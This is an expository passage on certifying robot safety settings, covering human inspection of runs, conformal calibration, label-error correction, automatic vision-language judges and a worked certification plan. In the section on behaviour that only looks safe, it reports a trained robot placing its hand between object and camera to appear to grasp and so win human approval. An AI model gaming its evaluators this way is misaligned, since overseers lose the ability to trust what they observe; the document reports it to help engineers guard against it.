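Engineers can judge whether the rules a robot must follow are strict enough by reading them instead of watching runs. Many researchers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "between seconds 5 and 10, stay at least one metre from the wall". They often claim that people can easily understand these rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers on formal rules of this general kind that made such claims, but none had tested them on anyone except the researchers who wrote the paper.

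They ran their own test with 62 adults, of whom 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the opposing players did not move. For each case, participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning every plan that followed them would win, whether no plan could follow them, or whether some plans would follow them and still lose. Participants earned money for each correct answer, with a bonus for the highest score.

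Participants were right in 45% of cases on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which participants approved rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they misjudged these unsafe ones more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people approved the rules once they had found one winning plan, without checking whether any permitted plan would lose. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. Translating the formulas into English did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English versions.

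Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to the inspection of real robots, because their participants were new to the task and had little to lose from a mistake. Reading rules is also harder than watching a run. In an earlier study whose data they reanalysed, students and researchers only judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is closer to judging a single run. They did better, but one group of students still had no significant success in recognising sequences that violated the formula.

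The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence about people watching robots, but the suspected cause of the errors could easily affect them too. An engineer who sees the robot pass a pedestrian smoothly has seen one good run at this setting, but the setting's safety depends on all the runs it allows, including those in which the pedestrian turns round.

### Behaviour that only looks safe

Even attentive people can judge only what the video shows them. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem in 2017, when they trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People could not judge depth from the single camera view, so they rewarded this behaviour. The researchers addressed this by adding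 lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

That robot went through many rounds of training on human approval. An engineer who tunes a setting by eye goes through fewer rounds but selects in a similar way, keeping the settings whose failures are hard to see. Suppose setting A fails in 10% of runs and a watcher notices 90% of its failures, while setting B fails in 20% of runs and the watcher notices only 30% of them. The chance that 20 runs all look clean is 0.91²⁰ = 15% for A and 0.94²⁰ = 29% for B, so B is almost twice as likely to show the watcher no failures, even though it fails twice as often.

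Plotted paths leave out even more than videos do. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and a pedestrian walks across its path at right angles at 1.4 metres per second. If the robot reaches the crossing point three seconds before the pedestrian, they are never less than 3.1 m apart. If it gets there half a second before, they come within 0.5 m of each other. The plot looks the same in both cases because it shows where they went but not when.

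Rempe and colleagues plotted their example scenarios as points along each car's path, leaving out the speeds and headings that their program also generates. If the points are half a second apart, as in the recordings they used, a reader can estimate a car's speed from the spacing. But a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres between points, more than its length of about 4 metres, so two cars could touch and separate between consecutive points.

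A plot of the robot's path also leaves out how other people react. The path may be smooth because a pedestrian jumped out of the way. If the engineers replay recorded pedestrians, who cannot react to the robot, they may instead see it drive through someone who would have stepped aside.

Near misses disappear in a plot because of its scale. On a plot 10 cm wide that shows a street 50 m long, a line 1 mm thick covers half a metre, and the engineers call a scene dangerous within that distance. They could not tell from the plot whether the robot passed a pedestrian at 10 cm or at 40 cm. Printing the smallest distance next to each path would solve this and give them a number they could use as a loss.

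### Settings tried and forgotten

Engineers who tune by eye rarely record every setting they try. They change a setting, watch a few runs, and change it again if they dislike what they see. Each rejected setting was a test and should count in any correction for multiple tests, but without a record nobody knows how many there were.

In the earlier example of equally dangerous settings, each setting had a 10% chance of failing on any run and was tested in 20 independent runs. The table shows the chance that at least one setting appears to have no failures, depending on how many settings the engineers try and how many failures they notice.

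| Settings tried | If the watcher notices every failure | If the watcher notices 70% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 23% |
| 5 | 48% | 74% |
| 10 | 73% | 93% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.5% |

If engineers report only that the chosen setting had 20 clean runs, readers cannot tell which row applies because they don't know how many settings were tried. The result is mildly encouraging if the engineers tried one setting, but nearly meaningless if they tried 20 settings.

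The engineers might try to save their result by assuming a generous upper limit on the number of settings they tried. At ten minutes per setting, they could have tried at most 480 in two 40-hour weeks. The Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value of at most 0.05/480, or about 0.0001. To certify a 5% limit at that level, they would need 179 clean runs of the chosen setting, since 20 clean runs give a p-value of only 0.36.

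More clean runs would not fully solve the problem if the engineers used the same scenes throughout. After watching one crossing 30 times, they may have adjusted the slider until the robot handled that crossing well, and a correction based only on the number of settings does not account for this.

Their standard of judgement may also have changed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they had previously left out. An engineer might begin to count a slight wobble as a failure once collisions had become rare, and so judge later settings more harshly than earlier ones. Kosovicheva and colleagues looked for this pattern in their driving clips and did not find it, so it may not affect people who watch for hazards. But nobody can check whether the standard changed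 without a written record of what counted as a failure.

### Removing calibration runs by hand

People also inspect runs to decide which belong in a calibration set. For STAC, the researchers collected 50 successful runs in each simulated task. They then removed by hand those in which the robot had succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example with jitter, so that the monitor would treat only acceptable behaviour as normal.

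This aim is sensible because a few bad runs can have a large effect on the threshold. With 50 runs and a false alarm target of 5%, the conformal rank is ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If two jittery runs had the highest scores, the lower of the two would set the threshold, and the monitor would not flag equally severe jitter in use.

Removing runs does change what the guarantee covers. Suppose engineers record 60 successful runs and a reviewer removes 10 of them for jitter. The false alarm limit of 5% then applies to new successful runs that the same reviewer would have accepted. The monitor may raise an alarm in every jittery run, so among all runs that complete the task, the alarm rate could be as high as

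50/60 × 5% + 10/60 × 100% = 20.8%.

The engineers may welcome the extra alarms, since they object to the jitter. But an operator who expects false alarms in 5% of completed tasks and sees them in 21% may well switch the monitor off. The engineers should therefore report how many runs they removed and why.

The guarantee for accepted runs also requires the reviewer to judge each run separately, by the same standard and without knowing its score, so that the accepted runs are a fair sample of acceptable behaviour. Suppose the reviewer instead removes the five runs with the highest scores because they look like outliers. The threshold is then the second-highest score among the remaining 55 runs, which was the seventh-highest of the original 60. A new successful run therefore sets off the alarm with probability 7/61, or 11.5%, more than twice the target.

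Removing dangerous scenes is riskier, because it can lead to missed warnings. In the earlier example with 30 dangerous scenes, the one with the child behind the parked van set the alarm threshold and caused false alarms in 44% of safe scenes. An engineer might decide that this scene was unrepresentative and delete it. The threshold would then fall to the highest remaining score, 1.9 m, and false alarms would drop to 17%. The calculation for 29 scenes gives an average miss rate of 1/30, or 3.3%, which appears to be within the 5% limit. But if the engineer always deletes the scene with the highest score, the true average is 2/31, or 6.5%.

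Engineers can have good reasons to delete a dangerous scene, such as a simulator error that made the child appear out of thin air. They should write down these reasons before they compute the scores, and apply them to every scene. A new scene in deployment must also be one that these rules would have kept, because the engineers cannot delete scenes that occur on a real street.

### Certifying the choice on fresh cases

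Engineers who tune by eye have a good reply to most of these objections. They can say that it doesn't matter how they found the setting, because they will test it on a fresh calibration set before anyone uses it. This is correct. Once they have chosen the setting, it is fixed as far as the fresh runs are concerned. If its risk is above α, the test passes it with probability at most δ:

P(the setting passes | R(λ̂) > α) ≤ δ.

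This holds for every setting they might have chosen, including the one they did choose, so they need no correction for the settings they tried and forgot. For a 5% limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, 59 fresh runs without a failure are enough, whether they tried five settings or 500.

The runs have to be fresh. If the engineers tuned the robot on recordings of 20 crossings, they cannot test it on new clips from the same recordings, because the setting may suit those particular crossings. They also have to fix the setting, the software, the definition of a failure, the risk limit and the number of runs before they look at any results. If they change the model's prompt or the braking software afterwards, the test does not cover the new system.

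The engineers also need a way to score the runs without missing failures. A simulator can record every collision exactly. If a person judges the fresh runs by eye and notices only 70% of failures, the engineers again need 85 clean runs instead of 59.

If a test fails, the engineers will want to adjust the setting and try again, but the runs they have already used are no longer fresh. Even with new runs each time, every attempt gives a dangerous setting another chance to pass. Five attempts with a 5% chance of error each could have a combined chance of error of up to 25%. The engineers can keep the total within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance for each later one. The first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 clean runs.

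Choosing by eye can therefore make a failed final test more likely, even though the certificate is valid. If the setting that looked best has a true risk of 3%, it meets the 5% limit but has only a 17% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. A setting with a risk of 0.5% has a 74% chance. Engineers who score a few hundred simulated runs per setting before the final test are more likely to find a setting with the lower risk, and they can still watch the worst of those runs to see what their scoring rule missed.

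The certificate also covers only the written loss. A robot that passes a test for collisions may still jitter, damage box lids or frighten people. If the engineers notice this when they watch the runs afterwards, they can reject the setting without weakening the guarantee, because rejecting a setting that passed cannot increase the chance of using a dangerous one. But they cannot accept a setting that failed because of what they see in the runs. If they watch the one collision in 59 runs, decide that the pedestrian was at fault and remove the run, they have changed the definition of a failure after seeing the result, and they need a new set of runs to test the new definition.

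## Human judgement that counts as evidence

A test on fresh runs needs a reliable score for each run, and for some losses only a person can give that score. People can also mark the moment when a run becomes dangerous, look for hazards that the written loss leaves out, and check a program that labels runs.

### Labelling runs

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers want to limit how often it forces a pedestrian to stop or step aside. They ask labellers to watch videos of 200 runs and mark each run 0 or 1. The labellers need a written criterion that someone new to the robot could apply. For example, a run might fail if a pedestrian breaks stride or moves sideways by more than one step while the robot is within three metres. The criterion should also cover unclear cases, and a cautious rule is to count a run as a failure if the video doesn't show what happened.

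The labellers should not know which setting produced a run. Suppose two stopping distances each cause failures in 10% of runs, and a labeller who trusts the longer one excuses 40% of its failures but 20% of the shorter one's. The labelled failure rates are then 6% for the longer distance and 8% for the shorter one. To prevent this, a colleague can shuffle the runs from all settings, give the files neutral names and remove any display of the setting. Some settings will still be easy to recognise, such as one that makes the robot stop three metres from people.

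*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes RoboArena, a blind evaluation of seven robot control models. Evaluators at seven institutions compared the models in pairs, over 600 episodes. Such comparisons rank the models but do not give a failure rate, so engineers who want to certify a limit still need a criterion for judging single runs.

Two people should label at least some of the same runs. Suppose both mark the same 6 of 200 runs as failures, and each marks another 4 that the other does not. They agree on 192 runs, or 96%, but much of this is chance, because both mark few failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

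κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of runs on which they agree and c is the share they would agree on by chance. Each marks 5% of runs, so c = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and κ = 0.055/0.095 = 0.58. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A value of 0.58 suggests that the criterion is unclear, and the engineers should improve it on practice runs before anyone labels the calibration runs.

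The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both people missed. Each person found 6 of the 10 failures that the other found. If neither raises false alarms and their misses are independent, this suggests that each found about 60% of all failures. The 200 runs then contain about 10/0.6 ≈ 17 failures, three more than the 14 they found together. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the share of marked animals they catch again. If both labellers tend to miss the same subtle failures, the true number is higher.

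### Correcting for label errors

Labellers can overlook failures and can also mark successful runs as failures. Let s be the share of failures they notice, as before, and f the share of successful runs they wrongly mark. The expected share of runs marked as failures is

q = sR + f(1 − R), and therefore R = (q − f)/(s − f).

The table shows q for a labeller who notices 70% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of successes.

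| True risk R | Share of runs marked as failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 15.6% |

The labels overstate the risk when failures are rare and understate it when failures are common. At a true risk of 5%, false alarms and missed failures nearly cancel, so the total can be correct even when individual labels are wrong.

To estimate f, the engineers can check a random subsample of runs more thoroughly, for example with extra cameras and in slow motion. To estimate s, they usually have to add known failures, because a random subsample contains too few. Suppose the labeller wrongly marked 4 of 200 checked successes (2%) and noticed 14 of 20 known failures (70%). If the labels mark 27 of 1,000 new runs, the corrected risk is (0.027 − 0.02)/(0.7 − 0.02) = 1.0%. This result is sensitive to errors in the estimate of f. Four wrong marks in 200 would not be surprising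 if f were really 1%, and the corrected risk would then be 2.5%.

Engineers who only need an upper limit on the risk can ignore f, because wrong marks make the robot look worse than it is. Since q is at least sR, the risk is at most q/s. If the labeller marks 2 of 200 runs, the engineers can be 95% confident that q is at most 3.1%. With the earlier lower limit of 49% for s, the risk is at most 3.1/0.49 = 6.3%, with a total error probability of at most 10%. If the labeller noticed every failure, the limit from the same 200 runs would be 3.1%.

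The formula also works for machine labels, but the corrected figure can be very imprecise if the labeller is poor. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to judge generated videos of robots. On 100 real clips with human labels, the model recognised 45 of 50 failures but marked 17 of 50 successes as failures. If a robot's true failure rate were 5%, the model would mark about 37% of its clips as failures. The formula would correct this to 5%, but f is estimated from only the 50 successes, which alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

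### Learning danger from a person with a stop button

Some engineers can recognise a dangerous run when they see it but cannot write down what makes it dangerous. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask a person to watch simulated flights of a small drone and stop each one when it becomes unsafe. The method records the drone's state at that moment, such as its position, orientation and velocity, as a danger state. In later flights, an alarm sounds whenever the drone comes close to any recorded danger state.

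They set the alarm distance r without holding any danger states back for calibration.

1. For each of the n danger states, they compute the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. They sort these n distances.
3. They set r to the k-th smallest, where k is the rank from ordinary conformal calibration.
4. The alarm sounds when the distance from the drone's current state to the nearest danger state is at or below r.

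With 25 danger states and a 20% limit on misses, k is 21. The proof adds a hypothetical new danger state to the 25 and uses the distance from each of the 26 to its nearest neighbour. By exchangeability, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 26. In practice, r comes from the 25 old states alone. Leaving out the new state cannot shorten their distances, so the alarm is at least as sensitive as the proof requires.

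This saving matters when danger states are scarce. For comparison, Feldman and colleagues trained standard classifiers on 15 of the 25 unsafe flights and calibrated them on the other 10. The lowest limit on the miss rate that conformal calibration can support is 1/11 (9.1%) with 10 cases and 1/26 (3.8%) with 25.

In the main comparison, a simulated drone flew towards a goal using a planner that had no information about four obstacles. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones, and tested on 500 flights. They also based the alarm on how close the drone was to states from safe flights, which reduced false alarms. The share of flights that became unsafe without a warning stayed within the limit. For the same miss rate, the method gave fewer false alarms than neural networks and support vector machines. A random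 forest that gave safe and unsafe cases equal total weight did about as well as the method.

The simulator stopped each of these flights at a collision, so no person labelled them. A second experiment used human labels. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights in which a drone tried to fly through a gate using camera images, and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Over 20 random splits, with 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for fitting, the alarm's average miss rate again stayed within the limit. The alarm can therefore reproduce one person's judgement, but nobody else labelled the flights, so the experiment cannot show whether another person would have stopped the same ones.

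Feldman and colleagues prove a marginal guarantee that, on average over sets of danger states, the alarm misses at most a share α of the flights that the labeller would have stopped. The alarm need not sound before the labeller would have stepped in, so labellers should stop flights early enough to leave time for a response. The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms, and it applies only to the same planner under similar starting conditions.

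It also does not cover what happens once the drone reacts to the alarm. The original planner collided in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues barred it from the area around the danger states, it still collided in 32% of 50 test flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles, where it now flew more often. They reduced the rate to 14% by letting the drone fly normally until its plan triggered the alarm, then steering it back towards a recorded safe flight. If every collision came from a missed alarm, a 10% miss rate would have led to collisions in about 5% of flights.

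If two people label flights, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm from each person's danger states and checking how well it covers the other person's. If both alarms do well, the engineers can pool the data. Otherwise they can keep both alarms and respond to either, which satisfies both people but causes more false alarms.

### Choosing which runs to watch

People who look for unknown hazards should watch runs from separate development scenes, and random runs show them few rare events. Sorting runs by how close the robot came to a pedestrian helps, but the most extreme runs may all show the same situation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, look for scenes that are both likely in use and show a chosen behaviour. If π(t) is the probability of scene t, b(t) the behaviour the robot shows in it, and b* the behaviour of interest, they draw scenes with probability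 proportional to

π(t) · exp(−(b(t) − b*)²/2σ²).

A small σ gives scenes that match b* closely, and a large one gives more ordinary scenes. The program draws from this distribution by making a small random change to a scene, running the robot in the changed scene, and keeping the change more often if the product rises. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs for each behaviour and discarded the first 5,000 because they still depended on the starting scene.

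In one case, inspection led Zhou and colleagues to set a larger safety margin. A simulated arm had to reach targets on either side of a table divider, and one of its controllers succeeded less than 15% of the time. They sampled the targets that this controller came closest to reaching, and all of them were on the left. On the right, the arm's elbow or forearm could catch on the divider even when the hand had enough room. They increased the clearance around the divider from 7–10 cm to 20 cm, after which the arm could also reach targets on the right. They describe the improvement as drastic but give no new success rate.

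The same idea works for a single component. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) search for likely images that give a classifier a chosen level of confidence. They found a scene containing only cubes and cylinders in which the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. When they removed one small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. Ordinary test sets contained few such confident errors, and most of those came from wrong labels in the data. Engineers could search in the same way for street scenes where a pedestrian detector is confident that nobody is there but someone is.

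If 8 of 20 runs chosen in this way show the delivery robot rolling backwards towards someone, the engineers have found a hazard but don't know how common it is. They can define a loss for it, for example 1 if the robot reverses to within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, and then measure it on randomly chosen runs.

### Checking an automatic judge

Labelling thousands of runs by hand is slow, so many researchers now use vision-language models to judge whether a robot succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge averaged 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts touch, none exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the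 judges tended to report success, which is the dangerous way to err in a safety test.

Special training helps a judge mainly on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on about 52,600 records, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by the same model of robot. On robots and laboratories absent from the training data, the judge would rank a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, slightly below the 90.0% it achieved before this training.

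Judges do even worse when they have to explain a result. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four judge models classified why a robot had succeeded or failed in 200 runs from each of three control models. The highest accuracy was 63%, and some judges often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing.

Model judges need to be checked against people even when they agree with each other, because they can make the same mistakes. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared three vision-language models and used the consensus of two whose agreement was moderate by kappa. Judges can err in either direction, and the one in *OSCAR* reported too many failures. Engineers therefore have to measure a judge's errors on their own robot.

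Prediction-powered inference, which can also combine a simulator with a few real runs, uses a small number of human labels to correct many machine labels. Suppose a judge labels N runs, and both the judge and a person label another n runs drawn at random from the same source. The estimated risk is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ m̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ),

where m̃ⱼ are the judge's labels on the N runs, and yᵢ and mᵢ are the person's and the judge's labels on the n runs. The judge's average label has the same expected value in both groups, so it cancels and leaves the expected human label. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the human labels are correct.

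Suppose the judge marks 120 of 2,000 runs as failures (6%). In another 200 runs, a person marks 11 failures and the judge marks 12, with 10 in common. The correction is (11 − 12)/200 = −0.5 percentage points, so the estimated risk is 5.5%. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.6 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, the engineers would need about 500 human labels for the same precision.

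This judge disagreed with the person in only 1.5% of runs. A judge that is wrong more often than the robot fails adds more noise than it removes. As a remedy, Farzaneh and Simeone describe multiplying all the judge's labels in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. The table shows how many human labels give the same precision as 100 would without a judge. It assumes unlimited machine labels and a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures.

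| Judge's accuracy | Robot's failure rate | Human labels needed at full weight | At the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 5% | 394 | 93 |
| 77% | 20% | 132 | 79 |
| 95% | 5% | 101 | 55 |
| 95% | 20% | 31 | 27 |

Even a judge with 95% accuracy saves no human labels at full weight when the robot fails in 5% of runs. The best weight saves nearly half of the human labels, but the engineers don't know it in advance. Farzaneh and Simeone present a method that learns it as the labels come in. It puts the corrected losses into an e-value, so the engineers can stop collecting labels at any time.

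The tests used 20 settings of a wireless network scheduler, 16 of which met a 30% limit on late transmissions. With 80 true labels, the bias-corrected method at full weight certified 94% of the acceptable settings on average, while using true labels alone certified 59%. With 2,000 true labels, the simpler method still certified less than 80% of them. After fewer than 50 labels, the method that learns the weight did about as well as the one at full weight.

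These results are probably far better than a robot developer could expect. Farzaneh and Simeone built the automatic judge from the true losses by shrinking them slightly towards their average and adding a small fixed error for each setting. Its scores therefore always separate late transmissions from on-time ones, which no judge tested on robots can do.

### From exploring to a certified setting

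The delivery robot's engineers can combine these roles to choose a stopping distance. They want a failure risk of at most 5%, with an error probability of 5%.

1. **Explore by eye, in 100 development scenes.** The engineers try eight stopping distances in simulation. For each, they watch 20 random runs and 20 chosen for close passes or odd behaviour. At 30 seconds per run, this takes 2 hours 40 minutes. They notice that the robot sometimes rolls backwards towards people.
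2. **Write the loss and compare it with human judgement, on 100 development runs.** A run fails if the robot hits someone or reverses to within half a metre of a person. The simulator can score this exactly. Two people label 100 runs, including many borderline ones, without knowing the stopping distance or the simulator's score. If they often disagree with the rule, the engineers change it and repeat the comparison on 100 other runs.
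3. **Freeze the plan.** In a dated file, the engineers record the loss, the software version, the 5% limit, the error probability, the number of scenes and five candidate distances. They will test these in order from 3.0 m down to 1.0 m.
4. **Certify in simulation, in 200 untouched scenes.** A distance passes if at most four runs fail, and testing stops at the first distance with five or more. This takes at most 1,000 runs. From the distances that pass, the engineers choose the one with the fewest needless stops.
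5. **Confirm on the real robot, at 124 crossings.** The engineers draw the crossings at random from the robot's routes and working hours. A person walks beside the robot with a stop button, and every use of the button counts as a failure. Two people label the videos, and a run also fails if either of them marks it. The chosen distance passes with at most two failures. If the labelling catches only 90% of failures, the engineers need 138 crossings.

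Throughout, the engineers log every setting they try, every change to the loss, every failed certification attempt, and every run they remove, with the reason for removing it. They do not need to correct for the eight distances they explored, because the 200 scenes are fresh.

After a change to the software, the sensors or the area where the robot works, the engineers repeat the last two steps with new cases. They can add the old scenes to the development set. They should also plan for repeated tests by dividing the 5% error probability among them. If they expect to need ten certificates, they can allow 0.5% for each. A distance then passes the simulated test if it fails in at most two of 200 scenes, but a distance with a true risk of 1% passes only 68% of the time. With 400 scenes they can allow nine failures, and the same distance passes 99% of the time.
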